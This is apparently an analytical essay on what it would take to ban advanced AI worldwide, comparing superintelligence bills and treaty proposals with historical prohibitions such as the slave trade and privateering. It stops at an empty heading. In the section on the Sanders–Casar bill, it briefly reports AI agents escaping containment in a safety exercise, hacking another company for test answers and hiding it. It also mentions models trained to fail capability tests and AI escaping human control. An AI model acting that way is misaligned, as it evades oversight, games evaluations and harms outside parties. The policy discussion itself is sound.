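# Conditions for a Global Ban on Advanced AI: Lessons from Abolition and Other Prohibition Campaigns

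## What a global prohibition norm is and how one spreads

Around 1780 the slave trade was legal in every Atlantic empire. British, French, Portuguese, Spanish, Dutch and Danish merchants carried captives from Africa to the Americas with their governments' approval, and the governments competed for the profits. A century later all of those states had outlawed the trade, including those that had gained most from it. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, the legal scholar Jenny Martinez describes how international courts in Freetown, Havana and Rio de Janeiro enforced the treaties against it, earlier than most people think such courts existed.

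Scholars of international relations have long studied how an ordinary practice becomes one that no government will openly defend. The question now matters to campaigners who want governments to treat the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. National leaders already use the term, as in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most current proposals for an outright ban aim at superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of these proposals would limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, measured in operations or in numbers of specialised chips.

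### What counts as a prohibition norm

Political scientists usually define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, following Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A prohibition norm is the narrower expectation, shared among states, that an activity is illegitimate and that nobody should do it or tolerate it, whether or not a treaty forbids it.

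Nobody can observe an expectation directly, but people who break a norm tend to explain themselves, and their explanations are evidence of the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which insisted in the 1990s on keeping landmines in South Korea. The US government made an effort to justify the mines, and it would have had no reason to do so if it had not recognised a growing norm against them. On this approach, a norm can exist while some states violate it, and researchers can study separately how much it changes what states do.

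A prohibition norm is easy to confuse with a treaty, which binds the states that join it and can be much weaker or stronger than the norm behind it. Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries*, found a strong norm against hiring foreign fighters alongside notoriously flawed law. Percy blamed the norm for the flaws, because states defined mercenaries by what they disliked about them, and that definition did not work as law. Activists have long disagreed about whether weak treaties are worth having. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, sets out both sides. Weak treaties may establish a norm that grows stronger over time, or they may lead governments to conclude that they need not take international law seriously.

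A prohibition regime consists of the treaties, criminal laws, police and, in the case of the slave trade, the courts described by Martinez that put the norm into effect across borders. A moratorium suspends an activity for a time and leaves open whether it is wrong. The International Whaling Commission adopted one in 1982 when it set commercial catch limits at zero and promised a review by 1990, although many governments have since come to treat whaling as unacceptable in itself. Other rules restrict only how states use a thing. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of poison gas in war but allowed its parties to keep making and storing it. *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* (Romaniuk and Grice, 2018) discusses the protocol as part of the long taboo on chemical weapons. An agreement never to let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon would likewise restrict only use, and every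 company would remain free to build the system.

### From accepted practice to rare crime

The first general account of how such prohibitions develop came from Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, who compared piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. Nadelmann saw a common pattern of four or five stages, which the reading notes *Nadelman* (2008) reproduce from the article:

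1. Most societies regard the activity as legitimate under certain conditions and towards certain groups of people, and states are often its main practitioners.
2. Jurists, religious groups and other moral campaigners redefine it as an evil, and open government involvement gradually loses its legitimacy.
3. The campaigners press all states to suppress and criminalise it, and to conclude international conventions.
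4. Criminal law and police action reach it throughout much of the world, and international institutions coordinate the effort.
5. In some cases the activity becomes rare, surviving on a small scale in obscure places.

Piracy and privateering went through these stages at different times. A privateer was a private ship with a government commission to seize enemy merchant vessels, and a pirate did much the same without one. Sixteenth-century rulers cared little about the difference, and Elizabeth I took a share of Francis Drake's plunder. Jurists meanwhile called the pirate an enemy of all mankind, and by the early eighteenth century navies were hunting pirates and courts were hanging them. Governments kept licensing privateers for more than a hundred years after that. On 16 April 1856, seven European powers signed the Declaration of Paris, which abolished privateering and invited every other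 state to join. Both practices had effectively disappeared by the end of the century, according to *Barbary Coast in the expansion of international society*.

The United States never signed. The naval historian Michael J. Crawford explains that it wanted a broader agreement under which warring navies would stop capturing private property at sea altogether, and held to this position until 7 December 1941. Yet it sent out no privateers in its war with Spain in 1898, so by then it was behaving much as the treaty required. It also had a strong navy and therefore less need of private raiders, and this case alone cannot show whether that or the treaty's influence explains its restraint.

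Nadelmann gives two reasons why governments build such regimes. The first is practical: a state acting alone, or with a single partner, cannot police an activity that crosses borders. The second is a set of moral and emotional forces that bring neither political nor economic advantage, among them religious belief, compassion, fear, prejudice and the urge to convert others. Nadelmann grants that regimes usually reflect the interests of the dominant states, and that successful prohibitions tend to mirror those states' criminal laws, but argues that interests alone leave too much unexplained. In this account, whether a regime works depends on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement as well as on conviction.

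### The life cycle and the tipping point

While Nadelmann's stages describe what happens to the forbidden activity, Finnemore and Sikkink focused more on what happens among states and why a government with no strong feelings about a practice would join in condemning it. Their "life cycle" of norms has three stages (emergence, cascade and internalisation), and they argue that different people and motives drive each one.

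In the emergence stage, norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who campaign for a new norm, try to persuade governments one by one. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and worked for the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. Commanders at the time regarded captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant had to persuade them that they could spare the wounded and still win. Norm entrepreneurs always face an existing norm like this. They need a new way of describing the practice, an organisation to work from, and eventually some governments willing to take up the cause. They usually also need to get the norm into international rules, since written rules clarify what counts as a violation, although women's suffrage spread without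 this step.

A cascade begins once enough governments have adopted the norm. The early adopters, together with activist networks and international organisations, press the rest with praise, censure, sanctions and inducements. Governments give way for reasons that have little to do with the norm's merits. They want to be seen as legitimate, partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries say. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Domestic campaigns, which were indispensable before the cascade, matter much less during it. The last stage is internalisation, when habit and professional training have made the norm so ordinary that people stop arguing about it, just as few people today debate whether slavery is useful.

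Women's suffrage provides the best evidence for a break between the first two stages. Finnemore and Sikkink draw on a quantitative study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, which places the threshold in 1930. Before then, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without it. The first twenty states took more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to adopt the norm, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

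Finnemore and Sikkink propose two tests for when a norm will reach a tipping point. The first is whether enough states have adopted it, since tipping rarely occurs before about one-third of all states have done so. The second is whether those states include critical ones, meaning states without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced mines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without the agreement of every critical state, as the landmine norm did when the United States refused to join the treaty.

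The one-third figure is best read as a rough description of two campaigns, for women's suffrage and a landmine ban. Twenty states had women's suffrage in 1930, and sixty supported a landmine ban by May 1997, seven months before more than 120 governments signed the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink call both of their tests tentative, and say that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict it. In both campaigns, the threshold was identified after the cascade had happened, and we can't learn from either how many norms reached a third of states and stuck there. The suffrage cascade also overlapped with a world war, the occupation of Japan and the first wave of decolonisation, all of which led to new constitutions for other reasons. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force may serve as a proxy for critical mass, but the landmine treaty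 needed forty, which is closer to a fifth of states than a third.

The test of critical states has a firmer basis, since it follows from what a given ban is for, but it is much harder to pass for AI. A large majority of the world's governments could renounce superintelligence without affecting its development, because the companies closest to building it are in the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that 21 countries joined the European Commission in asking for mandatory testing. For the same reason, a count like this by itself is weak evidence of how near a norm is to tipping.

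### Decay, and the suspicion of power

Both models run in one direction, from acceptance to prohibition, and critics have objected to that. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge in their life cycle model that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point, but they say much less about established norms that later lose support. *How Norms Die* (2014) criticises the literature for having mostly presumed change in a progressive direction, and cites torture and assassination in American security policy as evidence to the contrary. A year earlier, Deitelhoff et al. (2013) had noted that colleagues who spent the 1990s studying how norms emerge and spread were now describing supposedly stable ones as eroding or dead. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, examined six cases to identify the conditions under which a strong norm is abolished outright. They found that where no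 system of international negotiation surrounds a norm, its challengers contest it by ceasing to comply. García Iommi (2020), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, proposes adding regression to the life cycle as a fourth stage and argues that even internalised norms remain open to dispute.

*Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) disputes claims that four norms were dead or dying: those against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring a formal declaration of war. It finds that each norm had instead become obsolete, or that states had modified or replaced it. The paper also argues more broadly that compliance is a poor measure of a norm's health, because norms are embedded in larger structures and can recover from long periods of violation.

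Percy and Sandholtz argue that a resilient norm does not need near-full compliance. This is persuasive about torture, where the norm still protects other prisoners after a government has broken it. But if the campaigners are right about the danger of superintelligence, a ban on it would need near-full compliance, because a single serious violation could defeat its purpose and the norm's later recovery would help little.

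Wayne Sandholtz, with Kendall Stiles, has also proposed an alternative to stage models. According to UCI's *New book by Sandholtz takes historical look at modern day pirates* (2009), they argue that rules change through linked cycles of dispute. In each cycle, governments argue over how existing law applies to a controversial event, and the outcome changes the rules that frame the next argument. Sandholtz and Stiles apply the model to slavery and conquest, among other cases. Because it doesn't assume that rules move toward a fixed endpoint, it accounts for reversals better than stage models do, but it gives campaigners less guidance on what to do next.

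Realists, who explain the conduct of states by power and interest, suspect that moral language is a cover and that prohibitions spread when strong states find them convenient. The end of privateering fits this view well. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, a study of the Declaration of Paris, presents the treaty as a bargain in which Britain gave up its old claim to interfere with neutral trade in wartime, a sharp reversal of policy, and in return got rid of privateering. In 1856 privateering was still central to American plans for any war with Britain, whose merchant fleet was a very large target.

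Not all prohibitions work like this one. Women's suffrage offered no obvious advantage to the states that promoted it. In a later book with Peter Andreas, described by Zagaris (2007) in *Book Review*, Nadelmann himself gives weight both to American and Western European leadership, some of it coercive, and to a moral element that crosses borders. These two explanations are hard to separate when a ban benefits its sponsor. A ban that badly hurt its sponsor is a better test, which is a large part of why scholars keep returning to Britain and the slave trade.

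### Why a list of successful bans proves little

A more serious problem is that both stage models draw mainly on prohibitions that succeeded, since those are the ones with treaties, archives and historians. If every successful ban had a devoted moral campaign behind it, such campaigns might be necessary, or they might be common to nearly all attempted bans, including those that failed. A ban that took hold without some condition shows that the condition is not necessary, but successes alone cannot show that any of the remaining conditions made the difference. That requires comparing successful bans with failed ones. Price made the same complaint about research on activists, arguing that claims about which tactics work remain unproven until someone compares the campaigns that won with the ones that lost.

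Finnemore and Sikkink point out that many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's votes also organised a powerful international temperance campaign, but it never reached a tipping point. The campaigners' zeal, experience and organisation were evidently not enough to make a norm against alcohol spread worldwide.

Even with failures included, the comparison is rough because the cases are few and not independent. Nineteenth-century Britain was behind the suppression of both the slave trade and privateering, so several favourable conditions occurred together in one country. Whether a campaign counts as a failure also depends on when one looks, and some that look hopeless now may only be early. In 1900, half a century after Seneca Falls, New Zealand was the only self-governing country where women could vote in national elections, and a fair-minded observer would have listed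 women's suffrage among the failures.

With those cautions, the history of prohibition campaigns suggests seven conditions to test against failed and successful campaigns, and then against the facts of AI. The activity must be definable, so that states know what they are giving up. A domestic coalition must be able to move at least one important government. The campaign needs a moral framing that makes the practice seem intolerable. Those who give up the practice need substitutes they can afford. A dominant enforcer may have to make others comply and bear most of the cost. Rival states must be willing to accept restraint. Finally, breaches must be detectable.

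## What exactly would be forbidden

Naval officers could board and search a slave ship, but under an 1817 treaty with Spain, British cruisers could seize a Spanish ship only if they found captives on board. Captains therefore kept their captives ashore until the patrol had gone. In 1835 the two governments agreed on what became known as an equipment clause, which counted a ship as a slaver if it carried certain items, such as shackles, spare planks for a second deck, or far more water casks than the crew needed. Honest merchants also needed casks to carry palm oil, and the treaty excused them if their customs papers explained the load.

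The negotiators of 1835 were describing ships their navies had seen many times, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. People define it by what it could do once built, so a government that wants to stop it in time has to forbid something that comes earlier. Campaigners disagree about what that should be. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records an appeal to halt frontier AI in general, while Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain against superintelligence alone. Most proposals define the ban by an outcome, a dangerous trait, an activity or an amount of computing power.

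### Forbidding the outcome

The best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done "safely and controllably". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

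No AI system available in late 2026 fits that description, so a law in these words would not yet apply to any. It would also allow developers to take every step towards building one. Companies learn what a model can do by training it and then testing it, so the first proof of a breach would be the finished system. A developer could evade the ban by not running the tests, or by leaving the model bad at a few things. A system that outperformed everyone at science, hacking and persuasion but could not read a floor plan would arguably fall short of "essentially all" tasks.

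Lawyers who have worked for technology companies see a basic flaw in any definition by outcome. Companies' in-house counsel will study whatever diplomats sign to work out what it still allows. If the law forbids AI that could cause human extinction, nobody can prove a breach until it is too late to matter. Safety laws usually apply before any harm occurs. A drug company breaks the law by selling an unapproved drug, whether or not anyone dies, and nuclear inspectors measure enriched uranium instead of waiting for a bomb. Criminal law also requires that people can tell in advance what would make them guilty.

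Some supporters of a ban reply that sanctions and the threat of air strikes have done more than detailed treaty wording to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They add that a government that believed in the danger would not let a company exploit a loophole. That may be right for a government dealing with its own companies in an emergency. It is less convincing between rival states, since each needs to know what the other promised before it can accuse the other of cheating.

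The Statement is a political declaration, not a draft law. States condemned mercenaries without ever defining them well, and the Statement may similarly help make superintelligence illegitimate, but someone still has to write the law that would ban it.

### Forbidding dangerous traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also included any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition seems to have narrowed before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti,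 2026) reports that the bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", with no mention of matching it. The change matters because a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the best current models already match most people across a broad range of tasks.

The bill also forbids what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), in the American libertarian magazine Reason, these include any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Two of them are the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more, which are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving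 humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and deploying includes using it only inside the company. Criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations, and can reach 20 years in prison in some cases.

Reason argues that this would outlaw AI that people already use. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' statement, when they announced the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, which are both listed traits. Deception has also already occurred. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

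The charge is largely correct on the bill's plain wording, at least for the leading models. But Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a court might read "automate" to mean automating all of AI research, from the first idea to the finished model. Whether the broad wording is a mistake depends on what the sponsors want. People who think today's frontier models are already too dangerous may be glad to outlaw them, but they would then have to defend a much larger ban than the bill's title suggests.

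A developer could technically comply by training a model to fail the tests for a listed trait, though the ability might remain in the model and return with a little further training. The developer could also divide the work among several models, none of which has the trait by itself. The "could lead to" clause might cover some of these tricks, but it is also the vaguest part of the bill and therefore the part an American court would be most likely to strike down for failing to give fair notice.

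A ban could also avoid covering too much by requiring several traits at once. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill that would have the government assess certain systems but not ban them. The bill is concerned with systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A ban limited to systems with all three traits would spare most current products, but it would also come close to a ban on the outcome, with the same problem of acting too late.

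The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it has not become law when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

### Forbidding an activity

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human direction. A company would violate a ban on it by working this way, even if nothing dangerous had resulted yet. Most older prohibitions work similarly. The laws against slave trading and aircraft hijacking, for example, apply without anyone having to predict the consequences.

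On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect called on governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) opens by warning that advanced AI could escape human control, then turns to other dangers such as large-scale manipulation. Four days later, Brakel (2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director, made a similar demand in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, a response to the national leaders who had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

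To "limit" recursive self-improvement is weaker than to ban it, and campaigners describe the activity in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) calls it "AI that can build itself". Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, a public declaration, would bar designs that let systems "autonomously self-improve". When an interviewer asked Casar how the skinny bill would work, he pointed to the larger Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

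A ban on AI-run research would be hard to define because AI can take over research by degrees. An engineer may ask a model to fix a bug in the code that trains its successor. The model may run a hundred experiments overnight while the engineer chooses which results to pursue. Or the model may choose the experiments, judge the results and start the next training run, while the engineer reads a summary.

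According to Reason, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A law against anything that greatly accelerates AI research would probably apply to Anthropic now. A law against research without any human involvement might apply to no one, and a company could comply by paying someone to approve the model's plans without reading them. Neither law would restrict progress that comes from human researchers or from buying more chips.

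A workable rule would have to fall somewhere in between. It might require a named person to choose each large experiment, or limit how much computing power AI systems may direct without approval. Such rules are easy to argue about, but a company would at least know whether it was following them.

### Limiting the input

A major advantage of a compute limit is that it can be stated as a number. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties but no ban, whereas a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would use compute thresholds to ban large training runs. The U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction until Congress passes a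 law to protect the public from AI. It would block new data centres for harmless uses as well as those for frontier training, and it would not restrict what developers train in their existing centres.

Training compute measures the effort put into a model, which may not track how dangerous the model is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if governments set it below the amounts that developers commonly use. Better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued for five years under a fixed cap, a training run at the limit would match the performance of one that used about 180 times as much compute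 at the start. The real figure might be lower, because researchers need large machines to test new algorithms and a cap would probably slow that work too.

Developers could also stay under the cap by training several smaller models to work together, or by using far more compute when running a finished model. A treaty could count these as well, but this would require more rules and more inspection.

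Finke would in principle prefer to restrict dangerous capabilities directly, such as the ability to replicate without human help. But nobody has yet defined capability levels that would hold up against people trying to evade them, so Finke favours limits that are easier to verify. The negotiators of 1835 faced the same choice and settled for rules on equipment that slavers needed and most other ships did not, such as extra water casks. The nearest equivalent in AI is large numbers of advanced chips, although many more legitimate businesses need those than ever needed the casks.

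### Bans on things that did not yet exist

Governments have sometimes forbidden a technology before anyone used it. In October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. No army was known to have used such a weapon in battle, but prototypes existed, so negotiators had a good idea of what they were banning. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese state company was offering another blinding weapon for sale.

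Militaries gave up fairly little. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser, which was a real concession, but armies kept the lasers they valued most, for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors. The protocol does not prohibit blindness that these lasers cause incidentally. It forbids only the use and transfer of blinding weapons, so a state may still develop them. The words "specifically designed" also leave room for a weapon that blinds people but has another official purpose.

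Human cloning is a less encouraging case for campaigners, who lost a treaty by widening the proposed ban to include something that other states valued. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, governments quickly condemned the idea of cloning a person, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against it. Nearly all governments agreed on banning the cloning of babies, but several wanted to clone embryos for medical research, which the United States and its allies insisted on banning as well. The negotiations collapsed over that disagreement, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

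Heritable genome editing changes the DNA that a child will pass on. No global treaty bans it, but Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. China's large biotechnology industry did not depend on edited babies, and parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested instead. Most governments gave up little by prohibiting heritable editing, so their bans are weak evidence about AI.

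The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected many more cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb was never built. Maas argues that people underestimate how often this happens, partly because unbuilt weapons leave few records. They may also assume that an abandoned project would never have worked.

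That warning is fair, but many of the cases involved little sacrifice. Nuclear-powered aircraft failed because of cost as well as risk, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network for reasons that had little to do with danger. Maas grants that only a few cases seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion. The nuclear weapons programmes are the most useful for campaigners, since some of those governments badly wanted a bomb. AI also lacks several features that made restraint easier elsewhere. The projects that states abandoned were often far from any certain benefit, or were controlled by a single institution. AI companies compete with one another and can sell what they build at every stage.

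Two arms treaties came closer to requiring a sacrifice. Finke notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 both restricted weapons that nobody had yet built. The naval powers wanted bigger ships but accepted limits on tonnage and guns. They built cruisers up to the limit, and Japan built some beyond it before giving notice in 1934 that it would leave. The missile treaty lasted thirty years, but its treatment of future technology led to a dispute. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of space-based defences that used new physical principles, such as lasers, and many of its American supporters thought this reading made it meaningless. Both treaties restrained great powers for a time, but ended after one of those powers decided it wanted the weapons more than the treaty.

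### A treaty against superintelligence, and the jet engine

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), an essay published in the magazine *Persuasion* in June, proposes a treaty of this more demanding kind. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for human control of advanced AI. The essay describes superintelligent systems as vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Under the proposal, the United States would forbid their development at home and work with other countries on an international ban. Each member would prevent anyone from building such a system on its territory, and members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried to build one.

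Miotti thinks governments could monitor compliance because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are visible by satellite. The treaty would thus ban superintelligence, and governments would monitor the chips and data centres needed to build it. Members would still have to agree how much activity in a data centre counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, which the essay does not specify.

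Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has compared a ban on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920, 19 years before the first jet aircraft flew. A legislator in 1920 would not have known which parts to forbid, and might have obstructed useful work on turbines without covering the jet engine itself. Engineers later made jets safe by building them and studying the accidents. In a 2024 version of the argument, he wrote that we need at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about controlling systems much smarter than humans.

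The comparison has become weaker since 2024. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. This evidence does not show that these systems are superintelligent, but it puts lawmakers closer to the position of 1995, when negotiators could look at prototypes of blinding lasers, than to that of 1920.

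LeCun is more convincing about definitions. He believes that today's language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta in 2025 to found a company that is pursuing another. If he is right, a compute limit based on current training runs could restrict the wrong technology and miss the dangerous one. A rule about AI systems conducting AI research would be more reliable, since it does not depend on how the systems work.

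The analogy also assumes that people could learn from the first failures, as aircraft engineers did. Miotti and other campaigners think the first failure might leave no chance to learn from it. Miotti adds that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence may shrink until nobody can monitor them. In that case, a ban would become unenforceable before it was clear what to forbid, and governments would have to accept a rough definition or none.

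### Permanent, or until certain conditions are met

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its own prohibition on superintelligence once scientists agreed that development was safe and the public supported it.

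Genome editing shows the risk of conditions like these. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus". Nobody was responsible for deciding when either condition had been met. In early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might be permissible under strict criteria, which did not include broad societal consensus. He Jiankui made his announcement less than two years later.

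Finke studied how an agreement to cap training compute might end. None of the eight arrangements in Finke's survey, which range from nuclear treaties to the Paris Agreement, specifies when the whole treaty should lapse because it has achieved its purpose. They mainly cover members that want to leave early. Finke compares possible conditions for ending the cap by how well they track the real risk, how easily states could verify them, how much sovereignty they leave and whether they have precedents. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but isn't tied to safety. A condition based on progress in safety research and society's readiness tracks the risk best, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough. Governments might also relax the limits after a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the ban could then cause an accident on purpose.

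Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed for a frontier data centre. Finke includes this clause in case a state outside the agreement catches up, and would leave it out if no such state had a realistic chance of doing so.

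Governments would probably sign a conditional ban more readily than a permanent one, since they would only have to accept that nobody yet knows how to proceed safely. Its weakness is that a government could get the outcome it wants by refusing to agree. Under Finke's plan, the limits expire unless members act, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait. The prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence stays in force until its conditions are met, so a government that wanted a permanent ban could refuse to recognise any consensus.

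## Why Britain chose to suppress other countries' slave trade

A ban on advanced AI will need at least one powerful government willing to accept losses for it, as Britain was to end the slave trade in the nineteenth century. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of all the captives taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years making other countries end theirs. About 5,000 Britons died in that effort, which cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year.

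*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) defines a costly international moral action as one that a government justifies on moral grounds and that, on balance, harms its own citizens' wealth, lives or security. Many of those citizens must know about the harm. The policy's strongest supporters must also bear part of it, since otherwise they are merely using the state to impose the burden of their principles on others. The American liberation of Europe in the Second World War does not qualify, because the United States was also protecting itself, and foreign aid usually costs too little. The only case Kaufmann and Pape found that clearly meets the definition is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade.

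They think such actions are rare because few people care enough about distant strangers to give up a noticeable part of their own wealth or safety. A country that makes the sacrifice also grows weaker relative to rivals that don't. Most Britons considered slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, yet hardly anyone organised against it until the 1780s. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, compares them to people today who know that eating meat is cruel but keep doing it because everyone else does. Brown thinks people rarely act on their moral views, so why Britons began to campaign against slavery needs more explanation than why they thought it was wrong.

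### Twenty years to end the trade

The campaign began in earnest in 1787, when abolitionists founded a committee in London to coordinate local groups. Quakers and other Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England, supplied most of the money and organisation. They let Anglicans such as Thomas Clarkson and the MP William Wilberforce lead in public, because Dissenters had a reputation for wanting to reform everything. In 1791–92 abolitionists sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men.

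On 2 April 1792 Wilberforce moved to end the slave trade immediately. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, inserted the word "gradually", as Mullen (2021) recounts in *Henry Dundas*. The Commons passed the amended motion by 230 votes to 85 and later chose 1796 as the trade's final year, but the House of Lords shelved the matter. Within a year Britain was at war with revolutionary France. The French republic had freed its slaves, so British conservatives came to see abolition as a French idea, and one pamphlet accused Wilberforce and Clarkson of being Jacobins. The government banned large meetings and arrested the leaders of other reform groups, but it left religious organisations alone, so the abolitionist network survived.

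Wilberforce kept introducing bills, and the Commons kept rejecting them. The 1796 bill lost by only four votes, and Wilberforce complained that enough supporters to pass it had been at the opera that night. According to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*, popular enthusiasm could harm the campaign in these years because ministers were frightened of political movements among working people.

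By 1806 Napoleon had brought slavery back to the French colonies, so abolition now made Britain look better than France, and the victory at Trafalgar had made the empire safer. William Pitt, who had voted for abolition without ever making it government policy, died in January 1806, and the coalition that replaced his ministry was determined to pass it. In May Parliament banned the supply of slaves to colonies that Britain had captured from France, and ministers presented the ban as a wartime measure. In February 1807 the Commons voted by 283 to 16 to end the British slave trade altogether.

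Few of those 283 MPs were committed abolitionists. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Wilberforce could rely on about thirty MPs, whom opponents mocked as "the Saints", while the planters and slave merchants had between twenty and thirty-six. Most of the rest were landowners with no strong view on the slave trade. They faced demands to widen the vote, to give Catholics and Dissenters equal rights and to limit the power of the Crown, any of which would have weakened their position at home. Abolition, by contrast, mainly hurt people overseas, and it let an unrepresentative Parliament show that it listened to the public.

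### Emancipation

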